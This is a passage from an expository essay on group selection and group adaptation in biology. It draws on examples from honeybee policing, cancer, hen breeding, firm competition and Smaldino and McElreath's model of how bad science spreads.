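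A group adaptation, in their sense, is a trait that selection has shaped as if to maximise group fitness. Selection can do this only if within-group selection is absent or negligible. The trait need not be the best possible, since selection may not have had enough time to improve it. Gardner cites the theologian William Paley's observation that even a broken watch's intricate design reveals its purpose.

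The biologist Kevin Foster proposed measuring how close a group comes to its optimum by dividing its fitness by that of an ideal group. On this measure, the group with 80 per cent altruists scores 4.6/5.5, or 84 per cent, even though selection within it favours free-riders. A herd of fleet deer might also score well, although selection never shaped the herd as a unit. Gardner and Grafen consider the measure useful but say it measures optimality rather than adaptation.

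### Clones, equals and loners

Okasha and Paternotte accept this approach but find an ambiguity in it. Several of the six statements concern whether selection could change a gene's frequency. These statements can be read as being about either only the genes that actually vary in the population or any gene that might vary, including an imaginary neutral marker that some individuals happen to carry and others do not.

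Suppose some members of a clonal group get more help than others and so leave more offspring. No existing gene becomes more common within the group, because all members have the same genes. But a neutral marker found only in the favoured members would spread. If we count such markers, clonal groups satisfy all six statements only when their members also have equal fitness.

Repressed groups have the opposite problem. For example, a population might be divided into groups of four, made up of two asexual types, A and B. Some groups are all A, an equal number are all B, and the rest have two of each. Members of the same group have equal fitness, but the mixed groups do best. A and B then leave equal numbers of offspring overall, so neither becomes more common even though the groups differ in fitness. This contradicts the statement that differences in group fitness change gene frequencies if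 only existing genes count. The statement holds if imaginary markers count too, because a marker found mainly in mixed groups would spread.

Okasha and Paternotte do not say which reading is better. But they prove that, if imaginary markers count and mutation can supply any group phenotype, all the statements hold exactly when the members of each group have equal fitness. This strengthens the original result, since Gardner and Grafen had only failed to find a justification for treating other groups as maximising their fitness. On this reading, no such justification exists, at least when the objective is average fitness.

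Okasha and Paternotte also dispute Gardner and Grafen's argument that group selection should mean the between-group part of the Price equation because that part is what produces group adaptations. They show that contextual analysis, the regression method that separates the effect of an individual's own trait from that of its group, can express the condition for group adaptation equally well, so the result does not favour either method.

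Another objection is that groups whose members hardly interact, such as clonal aphids living side by side, can satisfy all six statements, yet Williams would have called any success of such a group a fortuitous benefit. Okasha and Paternotte propose a test that involves imagining genetic variation added to the group. If a slow zebra joined a herd of equally fast ones and left fewer young because it was slow, then the original zebras had equal fitness only because they were alike. In a group that repressed competition, the newcomer would have the same expected fitness as the rest. The test requires knowing what would happen in a changed population, so statistics about the existing one may not be enough to identify a group adaptation in Williams's sense.

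### What individuals maximise

For most social traits, Gardner and Grafen recommend treating the individual, not the group, as the agent. They argue that selection shapes individuals as if to maximise inclusive fitness, whatever the balance of selection within and between groups.

To calculate an individual's inclusive fitness, Gardner starts with its own reproduction, subtracts whatever is due to its social partners' behaviour, and adds the effects of its own behaviour on those partners, multiplied by its relatedness to them. Consider again the paired animals with a basic fitness of 3, in which an altruist gives up 1 to raise its partner's fitness by 4. Suppose that the partners are full siblings, with a relatedness of one half, and that one animal's partner is an altruist:

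| | If the animal is an altruist | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Own reproduction | 6 | 7 |
| Minus help received | −4 | −4 |
| Plus half of help given | +2 | 0 |
| Inclusive fitness | 4 | 3 |

Altruism lowers an animal's own reproduction but raises its inclusive fitness. Inclusive fitness counts only the effects of the animal's own behaviour. It leaves out the help the animal gets from its partner, because the animal's genes do not control how much help the partner gives. Gardner shows that Fisher's theorem still holds if inclusive fitness replaces ordinary fitness, so selection never directly lowers average inclusive fitness.

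One reason to doubt that individuals maximise inclusive fitness is that the calculation must assign each benefit to one animal. There is no obvious way to do this for the hunters discussed earlier, which catch prey only together, and the regression Gardner uses can divide the credit differently as hunting becomes more common. Sober and Wilson also object that genes such as the *t* variant in mice can spread without raising their carriers' inclusive fitness.

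Gardner and Grafen accept that such genes are exceptions. They reply that no species perfectly satisfies the assumptions behind individual adaptation either, yet that theory has still had great success in experiments and field studies. Gardner adds that treating organisms as optimal is a research method, not a claim that they are perfect. When a prediction fails, biologists usually discover they have overlooked something about the animal. This is a good defence of inclusive fitness as a working assumption, but it does not show that selection always maximises inclusive fitness.

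### How much within-group selection is too much?

Sober and Wilson use a less demanding standard for group adaptation. They define the group optimum as what would evolve if selection acted only between groups, and the individual optimum as what would evolve if it acted only within groups. For altruism, the group optimum is 100 per cent altruists and the individual optimum is 100 per cent free-riders. If altruism reaches or nearly reaches 100 per cent because between-group selection was stronger, they call it a group adaptation, even if within-group selection opposed it throughout.

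Gardner and Grafen accused Sober and Wilson of making a logical error by thinking that multilevel selection produces group adaptation even when it includes selection within groups. Sober and Wilson reply that they never said it always does, and that saying it sometimes does is not an error.

Sober and Wilson also object that Gardner and Grafen apply a double standard. Suppose that every group consists entirely of altruists or entirely of free-riders, and that altruism takes over. There has been no selection within groups, yet under Gardner and Grafen's theory altruism is still an individual adaptation because it maximises inclusive fitness. Sober and Wilson argue that this violates Williams' Principle that adaptation at a level requires selection at that level. They worry that if every kind of help counts as serving the helper's genetic interests, biologists will overlook conflicts between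 an individual's good and its group's.

Clarke, in *Adaptation, multilevel selection and organismality*, argues that neither side contradicts itself. "Individual selection" can mean selection among the members of one group, as Sober and Wilson use it, or selection among all the individuals in a population, whatever their group. In the second sense, individual selection has taken place even when every group is uniform, so altruism can be an individual adaptation without breaking Williams' Principle. Clarke notes, however, that Gardner and Grafen do not say they are using two meanings.

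The two sides also disagree about policing, in which members of a group stop one another from gaining an unfair share of reproduction. Sober and Wilson argue that policing is a group adaptation if it puts those who do it at a disadvantage but spreads because it helps their group. Gardner and Grafen reply that group adaptations cannot exist until something has suppressed competition, so policing is a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it. Clarke observes that this conclusion follows only from Gardner and Grafen's own definition of group adaptation.

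These are mostly disagreements about definitions. When two fig wasps share a fig, for example, they have more sons than would be best for the group. In Sober and Wilson's approach, such an outcome is a compromise between two levels of selection, while in Gardner and Grafen's, each mother is maximising her inclusive fitness. Both approaches can predict the same number of sons. Clarke likewise concludes that biologists can switch between the approaches without losing any ability to predict evolution.

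Some of the questions are factual. One is how strong within-group selection is for the trait in question, since biologists would predict too few sons if they treated the two wasps' brood as a single optimiser. Another is whether mutation can supply the combinations that a better group trait needs. Gardner and Grafen also assume that complex, coordinated traits evolve only where conflict is almost absent. Clarke thinks this might be an empirical claim, but one that is too vague to test until someone specifies what counts as complex design and how much selection is negligible. Gardner and Grafen leave open whether some other objective, a counterpart of inclusive fitness for groups, could justify treating groups with internal conflict as optimisers.

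A group can behave like an optimiser in some traits but not in others. Gardner and Grafen think that honeybee colonies have so little internal competition that most of their collective traits make sense as ways of maximising colony fitness. But they warn that even sterile workers can be in conflict over the proportion of males and females their colony raises. A biologist who asks what is best for the colony might therefore correctly predict how it gathers food but not its sex ratio.

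## How competition inside a group is suppressed, in nature and by breeders

A group behaves like an optimiser when its members cannot gain at one another's expense. Animal bodies and honeybee colonies come close to this state. For example, a body grows from a single cell, and honeybees destroy eggs laid by workers. Each arrangement removes one kind of competition, but some competition remains. Breeders can instead choose which groups reproduce, which can outweigh the competition inside groups without removing it.

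### The major transitions

Major transitions, as biologists use the term, are events in which independent units became parts of a larger one. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, lists the standard examples: genes joined together in chromosomes, ancient microbes merged to form the eukaryotic cell (the type found in animals, plants and fungi), single cells gave rise to multicellular organisms, and some of those organisms formed eusocial colonies. In each case, units that had reproduced separately came to share a reproductive fate.

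Fraternal transitions unite relatives, as when a cell's descendants stay together and form a body. Egalitarian transitions unite unrelated partners, such as the microbes that merged into the eukaryotic cell. Relatives already share most of their genes, so their main difficulty is reproducing as a group. Unrelated partners must also find a way to reproduce together, or one will multiply at the other's expense.

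Kramer and Meunier describe a major transition as a shift in how group fitness is counted. At first, a group's fitness is the number of offspring its members have. By the end, it is the number of new groups the group produces, because the members no longer reproduce on their own. Under Gardner and Grafen's formal test, a transition has occurred to the extent that their links between selection and group optimisation hold. They see abolishing selection among a group's members as the key step.

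### Starting from one cell

Almost every animal grows from a fertilised egg, so all its cells begin with the same genes. A skin cell leaves no descendants in the next generation, but the animal's sperm or eggs carry the genes that made the skin cell behave as it did. Those genes spread if they help the whole body to reproduce.

Starting each body from a single cell makes the earlier condition for altruism, *bF* > *c*, easier to meet. *F* is the fraction of the variation that lies between groups, which here are bodies. If each body grew from *k* unrelated cells that contributed equally, *F* would be 1/*k*. With ten founding cells, selection would favour a cell's sacrifice only if the benefit was more than ten times the cost, whereas with one founding cell the benefit only has to exceed the cost.

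Growth from a single cell also exposes harmful mutations to selection. Suppose a mutation makes cells divide faster but harms the body. In a body that grew from many cells, the mutants could exploit normal cells and pass into the next generation in greater numbers. But if an egg carries the mutation, every cell in the new body has it, so there are no normal cells to exploit and the body suffers the full harm.

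The protection is greatest at the start of life, because cells can mutate whenever they divide. But mutants that exploit their group do not always destroy it. Rainey describes microbe experiments in which such mutants, under the right conditions, helped found new groups, much as sperm and eggs do for animals.

### Defences against cancer

Cancer is selection among the cells of a body. A mutation lets one cell divide when it should not, its descendants inherit the mutation, and further mutations spread among them if they speed up growth. The body's defences limit each step.

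Many tissues limit how far a mutant cell can spread. The lining of the human gut replaces itself every few days from a small number of stem cells, and most mutations in its other cells disappear when those cells are shed. Most cells can also divide only a limited number of times, because the caps on their chromosomes get shorter at each division. The protein p53 stops cells with damaged DNA from dividing or makes them self-destruct. Immune cells destroy some of the abnormal cells that remain.

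Each of these defences can fail through the selection among the body's cells that it guards against. A cell that loses p53 survives damage that would have killed it, so selection favours the loss. About half of human cancers have a mutation in the gene for p53. Most cancers also rebuild the caps on their chromosomes.

Selection among animals favours better defences against cancer if they lead to more offspring. Elephants have about 20 copies of the gene for p53, compared with one in humans, which may help to explain why elephants do not get cancer more often despite having so many cells. A defence that only helps animals too old to breed adds few offspring, so selection does little to improve it.

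Normally a cancer dies with its host, and each new body starts again from one cell. Rainey discusses exceptions in dogs, Tasmanian devils and some shellfish, where cancers spread from one animal to another. These tumour cells have escaped entirely from the group of cells that made up the original animal. They have outlived that animal and now evolve as separate populations, like parasites.

### Fair meiosis

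Animals have two copies of most chromosomes. Meiosis, the cell division that leads to sperm and eggs, normally gives each copy an equal chance of getting into any given sperm or egg. Genes in the same body therefore have the same expected success, which suppresses competition between them. A gene can then spread only by helping the body leave more offspring, not by displacing its counterpart on the other copy of the chromosome.

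The *t* variant in house mice shows what happens when a gene's transmission is not fair. It gets into about 85 per cent of a male carrier's effective sperm but only half of a female's eggs. Averaged over the sexes, carriers transmit it 1.35 times as often as they would under fair meiosis. When it is rare, it can therefore spread even if it lowers its carriers' fitness by up to 26 per cent, since 1.35 × 0.74 is about 1. Under fair meiosis, it would decline if it lowered their fitness at all.

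The biologist Egbert Leigh explained in 1971 why cheating of this kind is not more common. Genes on other chromosomes are not passed on more often when *t* gets into more sperm, but they are passed on less often if *t* harms the body they share. Selection therefore favours genes that suppress *t*. Leigh compared the genes to a parliament in which a few members pursue their own interests and the majority has an interest in stopping them.

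Sex-chromosome drive shows that the majority does not always win, because a suppressor has to arise by mutation before it can spread. Fair meiosis does not apply to mitochondria, the parts of the cell that release energy from food. They descend from one of the microbes that formed the eukaryotic cell, have their own genes, and usually pass to offspring only through the mother. Maternal inheritance prevents most competition between the mother's mitochondria and the father's, but it creates a conflict with genes in the cell nucleus. In some plants, mitochondrial variants stop their carriers from making pollen, which would not transmit them anyway. Such a variant can spread if the plant makes a few more seeds as a result. Nuclear genes do travel in pollen, and they often evolve to restore its production.

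### Policing in the beehive

Honeybee workers in a colony are genetically diverse because their queen mates with 10 to 20 males. Workers cannot mate, but male bees develop from unfertilised eggs, so a worker can still have sons. She passes on more of her genes through her own son than through a son of the queen, and the rest of the colony does the work of raising him.

Ratnieks and Visscher (1989), in *Worker policing in the honeybee*, use relatedness to explain why workers might stop another worker from producing sons. A worker's relatedness is 0.5 to her own sons and 0.25 to the queen's sons, who are her brothers. Her relatedness to another worker's son is half her relatedness to his mother, which is 0.75 for a full sister and 0.25 for a half-sister. If the queen has mated with *m* males that father equal numbers of workers, a worker's average relatedness to other workers' sons is therefore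 0.125 + 0.25/*m*.

| Males the queen mated with | Worker's relatedness to brothers | Worker's relatedness to other workers' sons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 20 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

When the queen has more than two mates, a worker gains if the colony raises the queen's sons in place of other workers' sons. Ratnieks and Visscher found that honeybee workers discriminate strongly against male eggs laid by workers. The pattern across species also fits, since workers rarely reproduce in honeybees and some yellowjacket wasps, whose queens mate many times, but often do in some bumblebees and stingless bees, whose queens mate once.

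Visscher (1996), in *Reproductive conflict in honey bees*, measured the extent of worker laying and policing in ordinary colonies. He placed empty combs in four hives and collected nearly 2,000 newly laid male eggs, some within two hours and others after 16. He used an enzyme in the eggs to identify some that the queen could not have laid. After correcting for workers whose eggs looked like the queen's, he estimated that workers had laid 2.75 per cent of the eggs in the two-hour samples but only 0.29 per cent in the 16-hour samples.

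Visscher put worker-laid eggs into two of the colonies and counted them every 15 minutes to find out how fast they disappeared. The bees removed about 2.6 per cent of the remaining eggs each minute, so half were gone within half an hour. From this he calculated that workers had laid about 7 per cent of male eggs before any were removed. The estimate is rough, since only 12 of the eggs he collected certainly came from workers, and the data fit anything from about 4 to 14 per cent. Fewer than one in 100 worker-laid eggs develop, and only about one adult male in 1,000 is a worker's son.

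Policing in honeybees thus removes nearly all the benefit of cheating, but a few workers still lay eggs. Visscher estimated that about one worker in 10,000 does so, or three or four in a colony of 35,000. Policing may also be why so few workers try. Tom Wenseleers and Francis Ratnieks compared honeybees with several wasp species in *Enforced altruism in insect societies* (2006) and found that fewer workers lay eggs in species where policing is more effective.

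Policing can also destroy eggs that the colony needs. In early experiments, workers killed about 98 per cent of worker-laid eggs but also about half of the queen's. The researchers had moved these eggs with forceps, mostly into unrelated colonies. *Killing and replacing queen-laid eggs* reports much smaller losses among eggs left where the queen laid them. Over two days of the three-day egg stage, workers mistakenly removed 9.6 per cent of the queen's eggs in cells for males and 4.1 per cent of those in cells for workers. The queen refilled most of these cells within three days, so only about 1.5 per cent of cells of either kind lost an egg without getting another.

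Policing can fail if workers do not recognise which eggs to destroy. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* describes an experiment with groups of ants that had no queen. At first, only 4 per cent of worker-laid eggs survived for a day. After nine weeks of contact with such eggs, the ants let 76.7 per cent survive, compared with 24 per cent in groups that had received queen-laid eggs. The ants apparently learn to accept familiar eggs, so policing works partly because the eggs they usually meet are the queen's.

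### Is policing a group adaptation?

Gardner and Grafen see policing as a cause of group adaptation, not an example of it. They explain policing in honeybees by its benefit to the inclusive fitness of the workers that do it. Those workers gain by replacing distant relatives with closer ones, and what is best for them may differ from what is best for the colony.

Policing can also benefit the individuals that do it more directly. In some insects, workers that destroy other workers' eggs also lay their own, and biologists have suggested that policing first evolved from such rivalry. Destroying competitors' eggs can spread as a behaviour even if it does not benefit the colony.

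D. S. Wilson and his colleagues, who do count policing as a group adaptation, point out that a worker who spends time policing benefits all her nestmates, including those who do none. The group may gain a great deal from policing while each individual gives up very little. In the earlier example, altruists gave up 0.5 for a benefit of 5, and altruism spread only if *F* was above 0.1. If individuals gave up only 0.05 for the same benefit by policing, it would spread if *F* was above 0.01, so even slight differences between groups could favour it.

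The honeybee evidence fits both accounts. Relatedness predicts that workers should destroy one another's eggs, as Gardner and Grafen would expect, but a colony also benefits if its workers gather food instead of laying eggs. Species whose queens mate once could in principle separate the two explanations. In one such species, *Camponotus floridanus*, workers destroy worker-laid eggs even though they are more closely related to one another's sons than to the queen's. Relatedness to the males cannot explain this by itself. A gain in colony efficiency might, but it also increases every worker's inclusive fitness, so even this case does not settle the dispute.

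Gardner and Grafen are right that policing cannot have started as an adaptation of a group that was already free of conflict. But it could have continued to evolve after conflict had declined. If colonies whose workers made fewer mistakes in policing produced more daughter colonies, selection between colonies could have made policing more accurate. In its later form, policing could then be partly a result of the group adaptation it had helped to cause.

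### Selecting whole populations of beetles

Experimenters can make selection between groups as strong as they like, so they can test whether groups respond to it. Michael Wade did this with flour beetles in *Group selection among laboratory populations of Tribolium* (1976) and a longer paper in 1977. These beetles eat the eggs and pupae of their own species, so the number of young that survive depends heavily on how the beetles treat one another.

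Wade kept 48 populations in each treatment and started each population with 16 adult beetles. After 37 days he counted the adults. In one treatment he selected for large populations by taking as many sets of 16 beetles as he could from the largest population to found new ones, then moving on to the next largest, until he again had 48. In another he did the same but began with the smallest populations. In the controls, every population founded exactly one new population, so selection could act among beetles within each population but not among populations.

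Over nine rounds, the average control population fell from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed this to selection among individuals. If so, the beetles that did best within their populations were making those populations less productive. Inbreeding may have contributed, since each new population came from only 16 adults. The selected populations diverged from the controls within three or four rounds, at times by more than 200 per cent.

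Many biologists had expected selection between groups to be too weak to produce such a large effect. Wade's experiment showed that populations can differ in heritable ways and respond quickly if only some of them reproduce. But the experiment sorted populations by size every 37 days, and it did not show that selection this strong occurs in nature.

### Choosing the best cage of hens

Poultry breeders who select the best individual layers may be choosing hens that lay well partly because they keep their cage-mates away from food. Hens that share a cage also peck one another, sometimes to death. William Muir reported a different method in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996). He housed hens with the same father together in cages of nine, without trimming their beaks, and selected or rejected each family as a whole. For comparison, he kept unselected hens in individual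 cages.

Annual mortality in the selected line fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third. In the fourth it was similar to the 9.1 per cent among unselected hens that lived alone. Other measures improved as well:

| Yearly average | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen for each day alive | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| Eggs per hen originally housed | 91 | 237 |

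Most of the extra eggs came from hens living longer. Survival time doubled, while the daily rate of laying rose by less than a third.

The drop in mortality is so steep that differences between years may explain part of it. Muir's unselected hens lived alone, so they do not show how many would have died in shared cages in the same year. But J. V. Craig and Muir later kept selected, unselected and commercial hens in the same kind of cage, 12 birds to each, and far fewer of the selected hens died. Muir also caged relatives together, which makes cages differ more and selection between them more effective. A kin selectionist can reasonably describe the result as hens evolving to harm their sisters less.

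### Why the best layers can make the worst flock

The hens illustrate what geneticists call indirect genetic effects, in which one individual's genes affect another individual's traits. A hen's egg count depends on her own genes and on those of her cage-mates. If *D* is the effect of a hen's genes on her own laying, *S* is their effect on the laying of each cage-mate and *n* is the number of hens in the cage, her genes change the cage's total output by

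*D* + (*n* − 1)*S*.

A breeder who selects the best individual layers rewards *D* and ignores *S*. Suppose that peaceful hens lay 200 eggs a year when they live together, and that bullying adds 20 eggs to a hen's own total but takes 5 from each of her eight cage-mates' totals. In a cage with one bully, she lays 220 and the others lay 195. The breeder chooses her, and her daughters and granddaughters gradually replace the peaceful hens. When all nine hens in a cage are bullies, each gains 20 from her own behaviour but loses 40 because of the others, and lays 180.

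The formula gives 20 − 8 × 5 = −20, so each bully lowers the cage's total by 20 eggs. A breeder who selects whole cages by their total will therefore choose cages with fewer bullies. Selecting individual hens is dangerous when the traits that help a hen also harm the hens around her, but it is not always harmful. If a hen lays well because she digests food efficiently, *D* is positive and *S* may be zero, so her daughters will improve the flock.

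Muir's 1996 experiment had no line in which he selected the best individual layers, so it does not show by itself that this method makes hens more violent. He came closer to testing this in *Incorporation of Competitive Effects in Forest Tree or Animal Breeding Programs* (2005), in which he selected Japanese quail for body weight. When he ignored the birds' effects on one another, weight did not improve and mortality increased. When he included those effects, weight increased without a rise in mortality. Breeders therefore do not have to select whole groups if they can estimate how each animal affects the others.

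### The spider study

Biologists have often cited a study by Jonathan Pruitt and Charles Goodnight, published in *Nature* in 2014, as evidence of group adaptation in the wild. The study examined a spider whose colonies contain docile and aggressive females. It reported that the best mixture differed from site to site, that natural colonies had the mixture suited to their site, and that colonies with the wrong mixture tended to die out. Colonies moved to another site supposedly returned to the mixture suited to their original one. The University of Vermont publicised this last claim with Pruitt's remark that the spiders seemed to have no idea they were dooming their colony.

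These results should no longer count as evidence. McMaster University in Canada, where Pruitt later held a research chair, investigated the work and concluded in its summary of findings, *Research Integrity*, that the additional results in the *Nature* paper were fabricated and that the experiments behind them "never occurred". Among its reasons were that 14 months was too short for the reported work and that the timeline did not fit the spiders' annual life cycle. It also found some of the paper's methods misleading and unreliable. Its findings concern Pruitt, not Goodnight.

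The problem extends beyond this paper. In *Spider researcher Jonathan Pruitt faked data in multiple papers, university finds* (2023), Retraction Watch counted 15 retractions of papers by Pruitt and six other papers with corrections or expressions of concern. Reviews from before the investigation, including Kramer and Meunier's, treat the spider results as genuine.

Even sound data would not have settled the question because, as critics pointed out, the study had not ruled out selection among individuals. Gardner (2015), in *Group selection versus group adaptation*, argued that evidence that a colony's mixture affects its reproductive success does not show that selection has shaped the mixture for the colony's benefit. The same distinction limits what can be concluded from *Abundant empirical evidence of multilevel selection revealed by a bibliometric review* (2026), since selection at several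 levels need not produce group adaptations.

### What the members pay

Members of a group may still fare badly even when competition within it is suppressed. As a human hand forms in the womb, the cells between the fingers die, separating the fingers. A honeybee worker usually dies when she stings a mammal, and almost no workers breed. In autumn the workers drive the males out of the hive to starve. All of this can help a body or colony leave more offspring.

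Identical genes explain why selection favours the death of a cell, but repression of competition works differently. Gardner and Grafen explain that members of a repressed group may still have different ultimate objectives, but their actions are restricted so that they can increase their own fitness only by helping the group. For example, a worker bee that lays eggs is in conflict with the rest of the colony, which resolves the conflict by destroying her offspring.

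Equal expected fitness is also compatible with very unequal lives. If one newborn in 1,000 were chosen at random to breed and the rest worked until they died, all of them would have the same expected fitness at birth, so the colony could meet the condition for repression of competition. Gardner and Grafen note, however, that a group of clones can have group adaptations without any sterile members.

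Whether these costs reduce welfare depends on what the members can experience. A skin cell presumably feels nothing when it dies, while a bee might, and a hen almost certainly suffers when others peck her. Muir's selection of whole cages greatly reduced this harm because deaths lowered a cage's egg production. But if hens could lay more eggs by drawing calcium from their bones, the same method could favour hens with fragile bones, as long as they lived long enough to keep laying.

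## Selection among firms and among scientists

Competition between firms resembles Muir's selection of whole cages of hens, because a firm is a group of people. A firm whose members work against each other may lose customers to a better-run rival. But firms also belong to a larger group, the society they trade in, and what helps one firm beat another may harm that society. Laboratories compete in a similar way, for jobs and grants instead of customers.

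### Survival of the profitable

Economists usually assume that firms maximise their profits, though real managers rarely know enough to do so. Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economics can do without this assumption. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whatever their owners intended. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road. An economist who knows which road has petrol stations can predict this, although no traveller planned it.

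Alchian compared imitation among firms to heredity, innovation to mutation, and positive profits to natural selection. Firms copy the visible habits of successful firms, such as their usual mark-up on prices. Some innovation is accidental, because a firm that copies a rival badly may end up with something better. The theory predicts that if wages rise, firms that happen to employ fewer workers per machine will have lower costs and be more likely to survive. The average firm will then use less labour, even if no manager responds to the change in wages.

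Friedman (1953) used a similar argument in *The Methodology of Positive Economics* to defend the assumption that Alchian wanted to drop, that firms maximise their returns. Firms that fall far short of doing so are unlikely to stay in business, so economists can treat the survivors as if they maximised, whether they act from calculation, habit or luck. Critics objected that businessmen describe their decisions differently. Friedman replied that asking businessmen how they make decisions was about as useful as asking eighty-year-olds to explain their long lives.

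Friedman's conclusion is stronger than Alchian's. Alchian argued that a firm needs positive profits to survive, not maximum ones, and only has to do better than its actual competitors. If they are all badly run, a badly run firm will win. Long survival does not prove skill either. Alchian cited the mathematician Émile Borel's example of two million Parisians who pair off and toss coins, each pair playing until both players have won the same number of tosses. At one toss a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years.

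The economist Sidney Winter criticised this kind of argument in the 1960s, and he and Richard Nelson developed an alternative in *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change* (1982). They agreed that markets select among firms, but thought this selection produces efficient firms only under certain conditions.

Selection favors efficient firms only if their profits persist and lead to growth. A firm that had one lucky year has no lasting advantage to spread, and an efficient firm whose owner spends the profits instead of reinvesting them does not take customers from its rivals. Selection also requires inheritance. Nelson and Winter compared a firm's routines, its regular ways of hiring staff, setting prices and ordering stock, to genes. If managers don't know which routine made their firm prosper, they may abandon that routine, and imitators may copy the wrong one.

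Selection must also work faster than business conditions change. Suppose efficient firms have a tenth of a market and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the others grow by 3 per cent. The efficient firms would need about 114 years to reach half the market. If they grew by 13 per cent a year, they would still need about 24 years, and by then a new technology may have made their routines useless. Imitation can speed up the process, but weak competition slows it.

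Alchian had accepted part of this. He compared a firm to a nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks, which can climb to the top of one rock but may have to go down again to reach the top of the mound. He thought that in a changing environment a firm could not tell whether its latest change had been an improvement. Winter's objections therefore weaken Friedman's claim that survivors behave like maximisers more than they weaken Alchian's predictions about which firms will become more common. Manne and Zywicki (2014) still defend predictions of that kind in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*.

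### When the dirtier firm wins

Even if markets always selected the most profitable firms, those firms might not serve anyone else's welfare. The main formal argument that they do is the first welfare theorem. It describes a market in equilibrium, where supply equals demand, firms maximise their profits and people buy whatever they like best among the things they can afford. The outcome is then efficient, in the sense that no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off. The theorem requires that:

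- everything people care about has a price, including harms such as smoke;
- no buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices;
- buyers and sellers know what they are trading.

The theorem also assumes that people could always benefit from a little more of something. To see why it holds, suppose that another arrangement would make Anna better off and nobody worse off. What Anna gets under it must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. What everyone else gets must cost at least as much as they spend now. At current prices, the new arrangement is therefore worth more than people's combined budgets, which equal the value of what they own plus the firms' profits. But firms are already making the largest profits they can, so they cannot produce the extra value, and the arrangement is impossible.

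The proof fails if Anna would pay for clean air but nobody can sell it to her. Even when the theorem holds, an efficient outcome may leave some people very poor.

Suppose a town buys 100 barrels of dye a year. A clean dye factory treats its waste, while a dirty one dumps it into the river, where it harms people downstream who do not buy dye.

| Per barrel | Clean firm | Dirty firm |
|---|---|---|
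| Value to the buyer | 12 | 12 |
| Cost to the firm | 10 | 8 |
| Harm downstream | 0 | 5 |
| Net benefit to everyone | 2 | −1 |

At a price of 9, the dirty firm earns 1 a barrel and the clean firm would lose 1, so the clean firm must close or start dumping its waste. Competition between dirty firms then brings the price down to 8. Buyers pay 2 less than they paid the clean firm, but each barrel causes 5 in harm. Dye used to bring a net benefit of 200 a year and now brings a net loss of 100, so people as a whole would be better off without it. The market has selected the firm with the lowest costs, which are low because other people bear some of them.

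If the waste harmed the buyers instead, and they knew it, they would pay at most 7 for a barrel of dirty dye. The dirty firm could not cover its costs and would fail. A tax of 5 a barrel on dirty dye would also make it more expensive than clean dye. People downstream might get the same result by suing, if they could prove who had polluted the river and the case was not too expensive. Once firms have to pay for the harm they do, they can gain an advantage by using less fuel or labour, but not by moving their costs onto others.

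### Contests for position

The economist Robert Frank argued in *The Darwin Economy* (2011) that competition can also be wasteful when rewards depend on rank. Large antlers help a bull elk defeat other bulls but make it harder for him to escape wolves in a forest. If all the bulls had antlers half the size, the same ones would win and more would escape. Similarly, if all parents borrow more to buy houses near the best schools, prices rise but the schools have no more places. Frank proposed taxing people more steeply the more they spend, so that they would spend less on such contests.

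One objection is that people, unlike elk, can agree to stop. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in the 1970s that ice hockey players often chose to play without helmets, even though many wanted a rule requiring everyone to wear one. Leagues later introduced such rules. Some sports leagues also limit teams' spending on players, and laws limit working hours and the height of buildings. Frank takes these rules as evidence that people recognise the problem. But law and contract already restrain many contests, so how much waste remains for a new tax to prevent is an empirical question.

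Agreements to limit competition can harm people outside the contest. Two bakeries that undercut each other may both end up with lower profits, but their customers get cheaper bread. If the bakeries agree to stop, they gain at their customers' expense. Whether a contest is wasteful therefore depends on whether we count only the competitors' welfare or also that of the other people it affects.

### Laboratories that cut corners

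Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, applied the theory of selection to research methods. Students learn methods from the laboratories that train them, and productive laboratories train more of the people who later run laboratories. If a laboratory's success depends on how many papers it publishes, methods that produce more papers will spread, even if no scientist cheats or deliberately lowers their standards.

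In their computer model, 100 laboratories test hypotheses, of which only one in ten is true. Each laboratory has a power, *W*, which is its probability of detecting a true hypothesis, and an effort, *e*, from 1 to 100. Careful work takes longer, so in each time step a laboratory begins a study with probability

1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*.

Effort also prevents false positives. The probability that a laboratory finds support for a false hypothesis is

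*W*/(1 + (1 − *W*)*e*).

In the model, journals publish every positive result about a new hypothesis and no negative ones. After each step, the model picks ten laboratories at random and closes the oldest of them. It then picks another ten, and a new laboratory copies the methods of the one among them that has earned the most from its papers, sometimes with small changes.

Laboratories start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75. The formulas give the following results for laboratories that all have this power but differ in effort:

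| Effort | Studies per step | False positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

In the table, the least careful laboratory publishes almost nine times as many papers as the most careful one. It also makes about 60 per cent more true discoveries, because it does more studies. But it publishes more than seven false findings for each true one, and readers cannot tell the true findings from the false ones.

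Smaldino and McElreath ran the model 50 times for each set of conditions, with a million steps per run. When effort could evolve and power stayed fixed, effort fell and the share of false findings rose. When power could evolve and effort stayed fixed, laboratories ended up with methods that supported every hypothesis they tested. Smaldino and McElreath consider this result unrealistic, since no laboratory could get away with such methods.

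Good research has been compared to a public good, but one that is unusually hard to sustain. In many models of cooperation, groups of altruists leave more offspring because they help one another. A group of careful laboratories produces more reliable knowledge, but its members do not necessarily get more papers or jobs, so competition between groups may not favour careful work.

### What replication changed

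Scientists can expose false findings by repeating one another's studies. Smaldino and McElreath added replication to their model on terms that should have favoured careful laboratories. Journals published every replication, and each earned half as much as a new finding. A laboratory whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what the finding had earned. Replications made up 1 per cent of studies at first, and this share could evolve, but effort still collapsed. In other runs, they fixed this share at up to 50 per cent, which slowed the decline but did not stop it.

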